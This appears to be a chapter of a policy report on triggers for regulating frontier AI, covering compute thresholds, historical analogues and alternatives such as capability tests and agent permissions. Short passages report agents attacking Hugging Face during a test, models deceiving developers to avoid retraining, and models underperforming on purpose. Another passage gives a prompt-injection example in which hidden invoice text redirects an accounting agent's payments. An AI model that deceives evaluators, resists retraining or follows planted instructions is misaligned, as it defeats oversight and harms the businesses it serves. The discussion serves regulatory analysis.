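Governments can act faster through a procedure that is formally slower. The EU's Omnibus was ordinary legislation, which the Parliament and the Council had to negotiate article by article, yet it took only about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to entry into force. Over a longer period, the Commission has made no change using its power under Article 51(3), which is supposed to be quicker. The legislators had a deadline, because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied in August 2026, whereas the Commission had no deadline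 for deciding on the threshold.

A relative threshold avoids this delay because it changes without a new decision. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a developer planning a model of 8 × 10^25 must notify the regulator. If another company then announces a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the first developer's model falls below it, perhaps halfway through training.

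This makes planning difficult and gives the largest developer influence over other developers' duties. The company with the 10^27 run might announce it early to free its own smaller models from the rules, or keep it secret so that its competitors stay above the threshold. Erben and colleagues warn about such strategic disclosure and suggest that a threshold based on the general trend in frontier training compute would be more robust than one based on a single run. A regulator could also fix the threshold for six months at a time.

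Their most serious objection is that a relative threshold keeps rising as the largest training runs grow, even when better algorithms let smaller models gain a dangerous capability that once required a larger one.

Scheduled reviews make it easier for companies to plan, but also let them time their training runs and disclosures to their advantage. Suppose a regulator will decide in January whether to double a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer planning to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations might wait until February to start, or publish evidence in December that models of that size are harmless. The regulator also couldn't respond to a breakthrough in March until the next review, unless it had an emergency procedure.

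Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a dedicated body because it can respond to such a breakthrough at once. They accept that companies may face unexpected assessments, and that the body would need enough skilled staff and clear rules to remain accountable. They see close communication with technical experts as an advantage. But many of those experts work for the companies that the threshold affects, so this communication also gives the companies frequent chances to influence the threshold. Public records of meetings and written reasons for each decision would make that influence easier to notice.

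The regulator could combine methods to offset their weaknesses. For example, the permanent body could publish and explain a proposed threshold every six months, and the threshold would take effect after a fixed notice period. Outside those dates, the body could change the threshold only in an emergency. Erben and colleagues suggest both emergency powers and minimum periods between changes. The EU would probably need to amend the AI Act to do all this, because the Commission must now make each change through a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block.

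California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's threshold on a set schedule but can't make them itself. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold but has no schedule for considering it. A small change to either law would help. California's legislature could let the department adjust the number within limits, such as a factor of ten in either direction. The EU could require the Commission to decide every year whether to change the threshold and to publish its decision with reasons.

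A reviewer also needs reliable figures, whatever the method. In autumn 2026, a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much compute providers say they have used.

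## What happened to older legal lines of the same kind?

Governments have much more experience revising older legal lines of the same kind. American export officials limited the speed of computers that companies could sell abroad without a licence, and repeatedly raised the limit. Medical regulators have had to decide when software that advises a doctor becomes a medical device, and traffic regulators when a car that helps its driver becomes a car that drives itself.

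### A speed limit for exported computers

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so the United States required a licence to export them to countries such as China and Russia. From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures theoretical speed, whereas an AI compute threshold is a total number of operations. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, explains that a higher rating indicates greater raw performance but not how well a computer runs a particular program.

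The President could raise the limit, but a defence act for 1998 required him to send Congress a report on each change for the more sensitive countries. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, all the potential military uses of the computers, and how those uses would affect national security. The table shows some of the limits for countries such as China and Russia.

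| Date | Limit | Reason that officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Such computers were available worldwide and too hard to control |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Computers rated at 26,000 would be widely available by early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 | Servers close to that speed would be widely available by early 2002 |
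| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | MTOPS could not separate ordinary computers from specialised ones |

Presidents revised the export control limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and raised them nearly a thousandfold over eight years, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). On average, the limits doubled about every ten months.

Some increase in the limits was unavoidable. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. Under the 1996 limits, a company would have needed a licence to sell many of these to an ordinary office in China.

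### Why the auditors objected

GAO accepted that computers were getting faster but objected that officials set each limit according to what the industry was about to sell. In August 2000, for example, they expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS and set the limit at 28,000. Defense Department officials told GAO that the 2002 limit was based on the market and what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. That limit exempted computers up to 190,000 MTOPS, which met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

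Officials also had weak evidence about the market. They based the 1996 increase on a Stanford University study, but GAO found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that the computers were uncontrollable. In 1999, officials raised the limit on the grounds that computers were "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO could not assess that claim because no law or regulation defined either term.

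The President's report on the 2002 increase named ten companies that would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted them and found that only one was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not formally studied availability, because the industry had already made its case informally. There was also little pressure from lost sales, since in 2001 the department received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

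The reports to Congress also contained little analysis of the danger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 22 military applications in the President's August 2000 report, although a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The President's report did not assess how any of them would affect national security. GAO made much the same criticism in 2002, after the increase had taken effect.

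### What clusters did to the measure

The limit applied to each machine, but a buyer could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked as one. By 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set the following year. A research centre in India, one of the restricted countries, had its own cluster. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and much of the software was free. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

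Much the same thing happens when a scaffold makes thousands of calls to a model below a compute threshold. In both cases, the law measures one component, and the user gets extra capability by combining components after the sale.

Clusters were still an imperfect substitute. They were harder to run than to build because, without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some problems also cannot be split into parts for separate machines to solve at the same time. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department nevertheless told GAO in 2002 that clustering had made effective control impossible.

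GAO cited clusters in criticising the controls in 2000, and in 2002 it warned that raising the limit would give countries machines they had struggled to build themselves. These positions are compatible because clusters let a determined buyer circumvent the limit, but they took more labour and were less reliable, so the limit still delayed some military work.

MTOPS was a poor measure even of single machines because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. In December 1997 a group of officials, company representatives and academics found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The group still considered MTOPS usable for a single processor, but advised the government to re-evaluate any measure every two years. By 2000 experts in government and industry agreed that MTOPS needed replacing.

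GAO collected 12 ideas for better controls. One was to count processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Another was to test computers on a standard program, but designers could have found ways round any particular test. A third was to require licences only for computers fast enough to join the public list of the world's 500 fastest, an early version of a relative threshold. The Commerce Secretary told GAO in 2002 that replacing or abolishing MTOPS would require changing the statute. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 act's computer controls.

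### The new measure of 2006

In December 2005, the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, agreed to replace MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance. The United States applied the new measure four months later, after the President reported to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the measure changed. MTOPS treated clusters of cheap processors much like the specialised machines that mattered most for national security. It also counted short, low-precision operations, which ordinary chips had become good at, and so overstated those chips' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

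The new measure counts only high-precision operations and gives each processor a weight:

APP = Σ (W × R)

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of high-precision operations per second. The formula multiplies R by a weight, W, and adds the results for all the processors in the computer. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A vector computer with a peak speed of 1.5 trillion operations per second scores 1.35, which is above the limit of 0.75, so it needs a licence. A non-vector computer with the same peak speed scores 0.45 and doesn't need one. In effect, the rule set two limits on peak speed, about 0.83 trillion operations per second for vector computers and 2.5 trillion for the rest.

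The Bureau described the weight of 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared in practice. But officials had first decided which computers they most wanted to control, the specialised ones that few companies made, and then designed a measure to pick them out. In the 1990s, by contrast, they had changed the threshold without changing the measure.

The old problems continued after the reform. Availability still influenced the threshold, because the choice of 0.75 took account of Chinese clusters that were already among the world's fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress again fell short of the 1998 act's requirements. The new threshold also went out of date. In December 2009 the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it, and the President's report on the change reached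 Congress in February 2011, according to the American rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

Old thresholds also remained in little-read parts of the regulations. In 2006, one control aimed at countries that support terrorism still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 chip. The Bureau kept this threshold, converting it to 0.00001 in the new unit. It also found a 500 MTOPS threshold in a rule on processing licence applications, which officials had "repeatedly overlooked" when they raised the main limit.

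### Software that advises a doctor

American medical law has drawn a line between tools and something closer to agents without using a number. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so its makers need not meet the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four criteria:

- it does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment;
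- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The last criterion comes closest to the distinction between tools and agents. A doctor makes the decision in every case the exclusion covers, and the criterion is whether the software gives the doctor the means to make it well.

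FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, says a maker should show the doctor which patient data the software used, which data were missing, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and whether the test patients resembled the doctor's own patient. The doctor also needs time to consider this information. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because people under time pressure are more likely to accept an automated suggestion. In practice, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore fall outside the device rules, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot.

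Congress has not changed the four criteria, but the FDA has changed its reading of them several times. It published draft guidance in December 2017 and, after many critical comments, a more lenient draft in September 2019. The second draft would have spared some low-risk software from regulation even if the doctor could not evaluate the basis for its advice. The final version of September 2022 dropped this concession, and Arnold & Porter (2022) thought the limits of the FDA's leniency had "become more nebulous". The final version also treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options.

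Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA relaxed the guidance in January 2026. The agency still considers software that gives a single recommendation a device, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

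The FDA can therefore move the line quickly in either direction without waiting for Congress. This creates uncertainty for companies, since the same product could look exempt under the 2019 draft, regulated in 2022 and exempt in practice in 2026. The guidance is not binding, so a company that relies on it has no firm legal protection.

The line is still useful for sorting software. A program that summarises a radiologist's written findings can stay outside the FDA's oversight, but one that reads the scan itself cannot. Blood sugar data is harder to classify, because a single result is medical information while readings from a continuous monitor are a "pattern" that makes the software a device, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum between them. The test also depends on what the maker intends and provides. A hospital can buy software that explains its recommendations perfectly but give its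 doctors only 20 seconds per patient, and their approval may then be as nominal as an administrator's when clicking through commands.

### Cars that help and cars that drive

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a scale of driving automation in 2014 that regulators in many countries now use.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
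| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects mistakes at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

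The important line is between Level 2 of driving automation, where the driver must watch the road, and Level 3, where the car does. The level depends on the role the manufacturer designed the system for, not on how well it drives. A Level 2 car that goes 500 miles without a correction is still Level 2, and the driver must still watch the road.

The scale describes roles and leaves legal liability to each country. The driver generally remains responsible at Level 2, but at higher levels the law may shift responsibility to a company. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for how an authorised car drives itself.

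Tesla began offering Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in October 2015. By 2024 its more advanced system could follow a route through city streets and handle most of the driving, but Tesla still classed it as Level 2. Drivers who rarely had to intervene could easily stop paying attention.

Regulators responded mainly by adding duties below the line instead of moving it. In June 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds, as well as crashes involving higher-level systems. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. A United Nations regulation applied by European countries took effect in September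 2024 and requires cars with Level 2 systems to check that the driver is paying attention.

Drivers and courts can therefore still use the old line to tell who is responsible. It was a poor guide to which cars needed safety rules, and regulators took nearly six years after Autopilot's release to require crash reports and nearly nine to agree on common rules for driver attention.

### What carries over to AI

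| | Computer exports | Medical software | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could move the line | The President, with a report to Congress | Congress could change the test; the FDA could change its reading | SAE could change the levels; governments could change the duties |
| How long it lagged | Months to a few years for the number; over eight years from the first official doubts to a new measure | Nearly six years from the statute to final guidance, then over three to the revision | Nearly six to nine years for duties on supervised systems |
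| What changed | The number seven times, then the measure, then the number again | The reading, but not the test | The duties, but not the line |
| Did the old line still do useful work? | Partly, for specialised machines | Yes, especially for software that reads scans | Yes for responsibility, much less for safety |

Frequent revision did not by itself keep the export limit tied to danger. Officials revised the limit often and had to give reasons for doing so. GAO found their reasons inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006, but the increases went ahead each time. Many people want AI thresholds to be revised often too. A yearly review could fail in the same way if companies supply most of the evidence and a poor justification has no consequences.

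The 2006 reform suggests that a regulator should decide which cases matter before choosing a measure. For AI, the regulator would decide whether to cover only the few most advanced models or all models with a given dangerous ability.

The medical and driving examples show that human supervision can remain a useful legal idea after software has taken over most of the work, provided the law checks whether supervision is possible. Both sets of rules require more than a record that someone clicked to approve. The FDA asks that the person supervising have time and information, and the driving rules require the car to detect when its driver looks away.

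The comparison with export controls is limited because those controls were meant to preserve a military lead. Once a rival could buy or build an equally fast computer, requiring a licence achieved little. Availability is a much weaker reason to relax safety rules for AI, because a dangerous model stays dangerous when others like it exist. Progress in hardware also pushed the export limit only upward, while better algorithms give AI regulators a reason to lower their compute thresholds. Customs officers can inspect a physical computer, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them.

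Medical software and cars also differ from AI agents in other ways. Doctors are trained in the subject the software advises on, and the FDA treats similar software for patients as a device. The user of a general agent may know nothing about the task. Driving is one activity, and a crash is usually obvious immediately, so NHTSA could ask for reports of every serious crash. An agent may delete the wrong records or favour the wrong applicants for months before anyone notices.

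Both regulators could also use older and broader powers. NHTSA can seek the recall of a defective car at any level of automation. The Cures Act lets the government bring an exempt program back under the device rules if the program is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health. The European Commission has a similar power over models below its compute threshold, but California does not.

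## What could replace or supplement these triggers?

When American officials replaced MTOPS in 2006, they changed what they measured instead of just raising the limit again. AI regulators could do the same. They could add inference to the compute count, though this would bring the weighting problem described earlier. They could also test what a model can do, look at how much its developer spends, count its users, or check what an agent has permission to do.

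A good trigger would meet five criteria: developers could tell before release whether it applied to them, and it would be easy to apply, hard to game, closely tied to the risk in question, and useful for years without revision. None of the candidates meets all five. The table rates them roughly and includes training compute for comparison.

| Trigger | Known before release? | Cheap to apply? | Hard to game? | Closely tied to risk? | Stable over time? |
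|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, even before training | Yes | Fairly | No | No |
| Capability tests | Yes, but only once the model exists | General exams yes, tests for dangerous abilities often not | No | Fairly | No |
| Developer's spending on AI | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Only for the largest developers | Fairly |
| Number of users | No | Yes, for large services | Fairly | For bias yes, for catastrophe no | Fairly |
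| An agent's permissions | Often only when a customer sets them | Yes for each agent, but there are many agents | Fairly | For harm done by acting, yes | Yes |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed California's first bill, recommends basing the trigger on the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use revenue or number of employees. One meant to prevent misuse could test for the dangerous ability, and one meant to address disruption across society could count users.

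Practical problems narrow the choice of trigger. A regulator can hardly require a developer to manage its training data in a particular way if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. Outsiders also need a way to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that led to widespread inaction because it let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them.

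### Testing what a model can do

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a capability test designed for the European Commission's research centre. The test offers a way to decide whether a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

The method combines a model's scores on six public benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine learning. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that best accounts for the differences between models. In a trial with 33 models and four of the benchmarks, it produced this formula:

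S = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

Here a is the model's score on a broad exam (MMLU-Pro), b on hard science questions (GPQA-diamond), c on hard mathematics (MATH-level-5) and d on short programming tasks (HumanEval), each between 0 and 1. The combined score accounts for 69% of the variation in the benchmark scores. The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model with a combined score at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, which had a combined score of 0.99.

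Two models in the trial show how far this test can differ from a compute threshold. According to DeepSeek's technical report, DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The short formula therefore gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Combined score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
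| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |

The European compute threshold covers the lower-scoring model, which used more than ten times as much compute, and leaves out the higher-scoring one.

The trial also shows that a test can underrate a capable model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. A regulator who trusted that result would have exempted one of the strongest open models of early 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say a real test would have to be much more rigorous.

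Testing models in stages would keep the cost down. As a rule of thumb, no benchmark should cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days. Every model would start with a broad exam, and any that scored below, say, 65% would need no further tests. The rest would move on to science and mathematics, and only those that did well there would take the more expensive programming tests. Most small developers could then rule themselves out in an afternoon or so.

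To stop developers from failing the tests on purpose, Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got a better result using the same methods, it would override the developer's. They also expect concern for their reputation to discourage developers from failing on purpose, since customers compare the same scores. This deterrent is weak for models that developers use only internally.

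### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score close to the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark when the top three models score within a percentage point of the maximum. They say two of their six benchmarks may already have been at or near that point when they published. Their choice of GPT-4o as the reference model was based on the models available in February 2025, and by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They recommend updating the benchmarks, cut-offs and instructions every six months.

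A third benchmark on their list, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems it checked had tests that rejected correct solutions.

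Very hard tests can become outdated almost as fast. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even so, a regulator who had used Tier 4 to identify the most advanced models would have needed a new test after 14 months.

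Once all good models pass a test, it no longer ranks them. This matters less if the regulator wants to find every model that has reached a fixed level of ability, because a pass still shows that a model can do the task, provided it did not memorise the answers.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, so they were acting on the knowledge that they were being scored. Early experiments also suggest that advanced models may deceive their developers to avoid retraining, though researchers dispute whether this predicts behaviour in ordinary use. Secret questions protect against memorised answers, but if the model can tell from the setting that it is being tested, a low score may show only how it behaves in tests.

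### Testing for harmful behaviour

A model's general ability is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model may do only moderately well on general exams and still be good at helping with a cyberattack. He proposes a "dual trigger" that considers both a model's general capabilities and its performance on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour.

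Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One manipulation test has a model try to persuade another model to hand over money, which may be a poor measure of how well it would persuade a person. A survey found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover a very narrow subject, and many use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

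To save money, Vanschoren would start with cheap tests of general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that did well, raised concerns, or were meant for sensitive fields such as medicine would go on to expensive tests for things like weapons knowledge. Under this scheme, a model with moderate general ability but unusual knowledge of biology could pass the first stage without anyone testing what it knows about weapons.

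Safety benchmarks also tend to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but further training can remove this safeguard. The Commission does not count safeguards when it classifies a model, so a test used for classification would have to measure what the model can do without them.

Capability triggers can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities. If a developer takes on new duties when it finds that its model can help make a weapon, it has a reason not to run the test. A regulator can avoid this by making the tests compulsory, but it then needs a simpler trigger to decide who must run them.

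In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define frontier models. The federal body would base its definition on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it over time. That could keep state definitions from diverging, but the federal body would face the same problems with its tests.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

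*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, would base the law on the company. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Because planned spending counts, the law could cover a company with few customers before it released anything, which California's $500 million revenue test can't do.

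They argue that companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed California's first bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that did better than many frontier models at programming and mathematics. It was almost certainly below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A trigger based on OpenAI's spending would have covered all the company's models, regardless of size.

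Placing the duties on the company would also avoid some awkward questions about compute. Suppose a developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient network design, then uses that design to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. Lawmakers who rely on compute must decide whether the old model's duties also apply to the new one. If the duties belong to the company, they are the same either way.

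Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a skilled agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Each may not be very dangerous alone, but someone could use them together. Rules about how a company handles its most powerful model might miss all of these cases.

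The paper compares AI developers with banks and drug companies. Regulators can approve medicines individually because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as a whole because its products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail. Developers who run their own models and keep changing them resemble banks. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer has little control over a model once people have downloaded it, much as a drug company has little control over a pill it has sold.

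Company-wide duties would also remove the need to define what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangers it had found, and report important decisions in between, whether it called a change an update, a new model or a new product.

A spending test is easy to apply to a company that does little except AI. It is harder to apply to a conglomerate, which must separate spending on general-purpose AI research from spending on chip design, advertising software and so on. A developer might also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

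They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold. That seems likely, but a fixed sum of money can go out of date too. If a company's research budget triples every year, it grows from $100 million to $1 billion in just over two years.

The trigger is weakest when a small or new company builds a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size for this reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a very influential model. Such measures can also cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude those firms but could still miss small developers. On the estimates given earlier, an ability that took $7 million of computing in 2023 might take about $260,000 three years later, less than a thousandth of the proposed threshold.

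Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread widely, rules for the largest developers may not be enough, though they think such rules will still be necessary because new dangers will keep appearing at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for models those rules don't cover. Strict controls on who may possess a capable model could threaten personal liberty, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

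According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering another company-based approach, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. This industry body's rules would legally bind every frontier developer, so someone would still have to decide which companies are frontier developers.

### Counting users

The AI Act already uses 10,000 business users in the EU as one marker of a model's reach. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a fuller measure in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They count people who interact with a model directly, but not those who only read an article it wrote, since that would include almost everyone on the internet.

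Under the proposal, companies that make a model available would report each month how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests. Suppose a developer sells access to 500 companies, and one of them runs a homework app with two million pupils. The developer sees only 500 customers, so the app's operator would also have to report, and the regulator would add up the figures. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect that to make little difference. Services with few users would not have to report.

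Most large services already keep such figures, so reporting them would cost little. The regulator could not easily replace them with public data. Downloads and news mentions indicate how well known a model is, not how many people use it, and surveys are no substitute because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. The study leaves open how many requests make someone a user and whether the AI Act lets the regulator demand these reports.

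Reach is a good guide to harms that grow with the number of users. A chatbot with a slight political bias has little effect on any one person, but it could shift public debate if millions of people ask it about politics. This could happen even if the model isn't advanced. Röttger and colleagues think that such harm is almost certainly occurring already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

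A trigger based on user numbers would take effect too late for the most serious risks. A model has no public users while its developer is testing it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. A thief can also steal an unreleased model, and a single user could build a weapon with a model's help. The count would also miss people who run a downloaded model privately.

A trigger based on how widely a model is used would suit different duties from a compute threshold. Regular tests for political or cultural bias make sense for a popular model of moderate ability, but expensive protection for its weights may not. Current European rules do not separate these two kinds of duty well, because the risks that the code of practice prioritizes all concern advanced capabilities.

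### What an agent has permission to do

For agents, the trigger could be what the system is permitted to do. Permissions to spend money, run code, alter records and act unattended seem especially important. EU law already works a little like this. According to Nannini and colleagues' survey of agents, a marketing agent that publishes on online platforms can fall under the Digital Services Act, while one that only drafts posts for its user may not.

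Suppose two companies buy the same accounting agent, built on the same model, and give it different permissions.

| Permission | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Prepares payments but cannot send them | Sends payments of up to €2,000 each |
| Run code | No | Any code on the accounts server |
| Alter records | Adds notes to invoices | Changes suppliers' bank details |
| Act unattended | No, an employee approves each payment | Yes, from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. |

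A criminal sends both companies an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the criminal's. At company A, the agent may prepare a payment to the wrong account, but an employee has a chance to notice. At company B, it can change the details and start paying. If it can make 20 payments an hour, the most it could lose overnight is:

€2,000 × 20 × 14 = €560,000

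A law might impose extra duties, such as detailed logs and tests with false invoices, on any agent that could lose more than €50,000 before a person next checked its work. Only company B would have these duties. It could escape them by limiting the agent to €40,000 a night, which would also make the agent safer. By contrast, a developer who stays just below a compute threshold by using a better algorithm may have a model that is just as dangerous.

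Company B might instead run 14 agents with a limit of €40,000 each, which brings the possible loss back to €560,000. The law would therefore have to apply to the combined limits of all the agents one company controls. It would also have to treat permission to run any code as very broad, because an agent with that permission might find the payment system's password on the server and get round its own limit. Nannini and colleagues list enforcing minimal permissions outside the model as a particular challenge for agents, and report that a draft European standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

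An agent's permissions are easier to check than its position on a scale of autonomy. They should also last longer as a trigger than a benchmark, because whether an agent can send a payment remains a yes-or-no question however capable models become. A permission trigger could also apply before release, for example to any agent under test that can reach the internet.

The drawback is that hundreds of thousands of businesses may set permissions for agents, often after buying them, and a regulator can't get to know that many companies the way it can a few dozen developers. The law could make the agent's provider responsible for safe default settings and working limits, and the customer responsible for any changes to them. Regulators would still have to rely mostly on spot checks and incident reports.

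Permissions also don't indicate whether a system can do harm through advice. A chatbot with no permissions can explain how to make a poison, and a program that only ranks job applicants can discriminate against them. These cases still require tests of capability or rules about use.

### Requiring both tests or either one

The two main ways to combine triggers are to require both, as California does with compute and revenue for its heavier duties, and to make either one enough. The table applies a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a revenue threshold of $500 million and a capability test to six invented models.

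| Model | Compute | Developer's revenue | Capability test | Really dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Large company's best model | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | High | Yes |
| B. Start-up's best model | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | High | Yes |
| C. Small model distilled from a larger one | 5 × 10^24 | $20 million | High | Yes |
| D. Start-up's inefficient multilingual model | 1.5 × 10^26 | $30 million | Low | No |
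| E. Small model that memorised the test | 10^24 | $5 million | High | No |
| F. Model that does badly on purpose when tested | 8 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Low | Yes |

The choice of rule changes which mistakes the law makes:

| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | A, B, D | C, F | D |
| Both compute and revenue | A | B, C, F | None |
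| Either compute or capability | A, B, C, D, E | F | D, E |

Adding a second condition to a compute threshold can only reduce the number of models covered if a model must meet both conditions, and can only increase it if meeting either is enough. For example, a rule that also requires a minimum revenue exempts harmless start-ups, but it exempts dangerous ones too. A rule that accepts high capability as an alternative to high compute covers distilled models that fall below the compute threshold, along with models that scored well only because they memorised the test.

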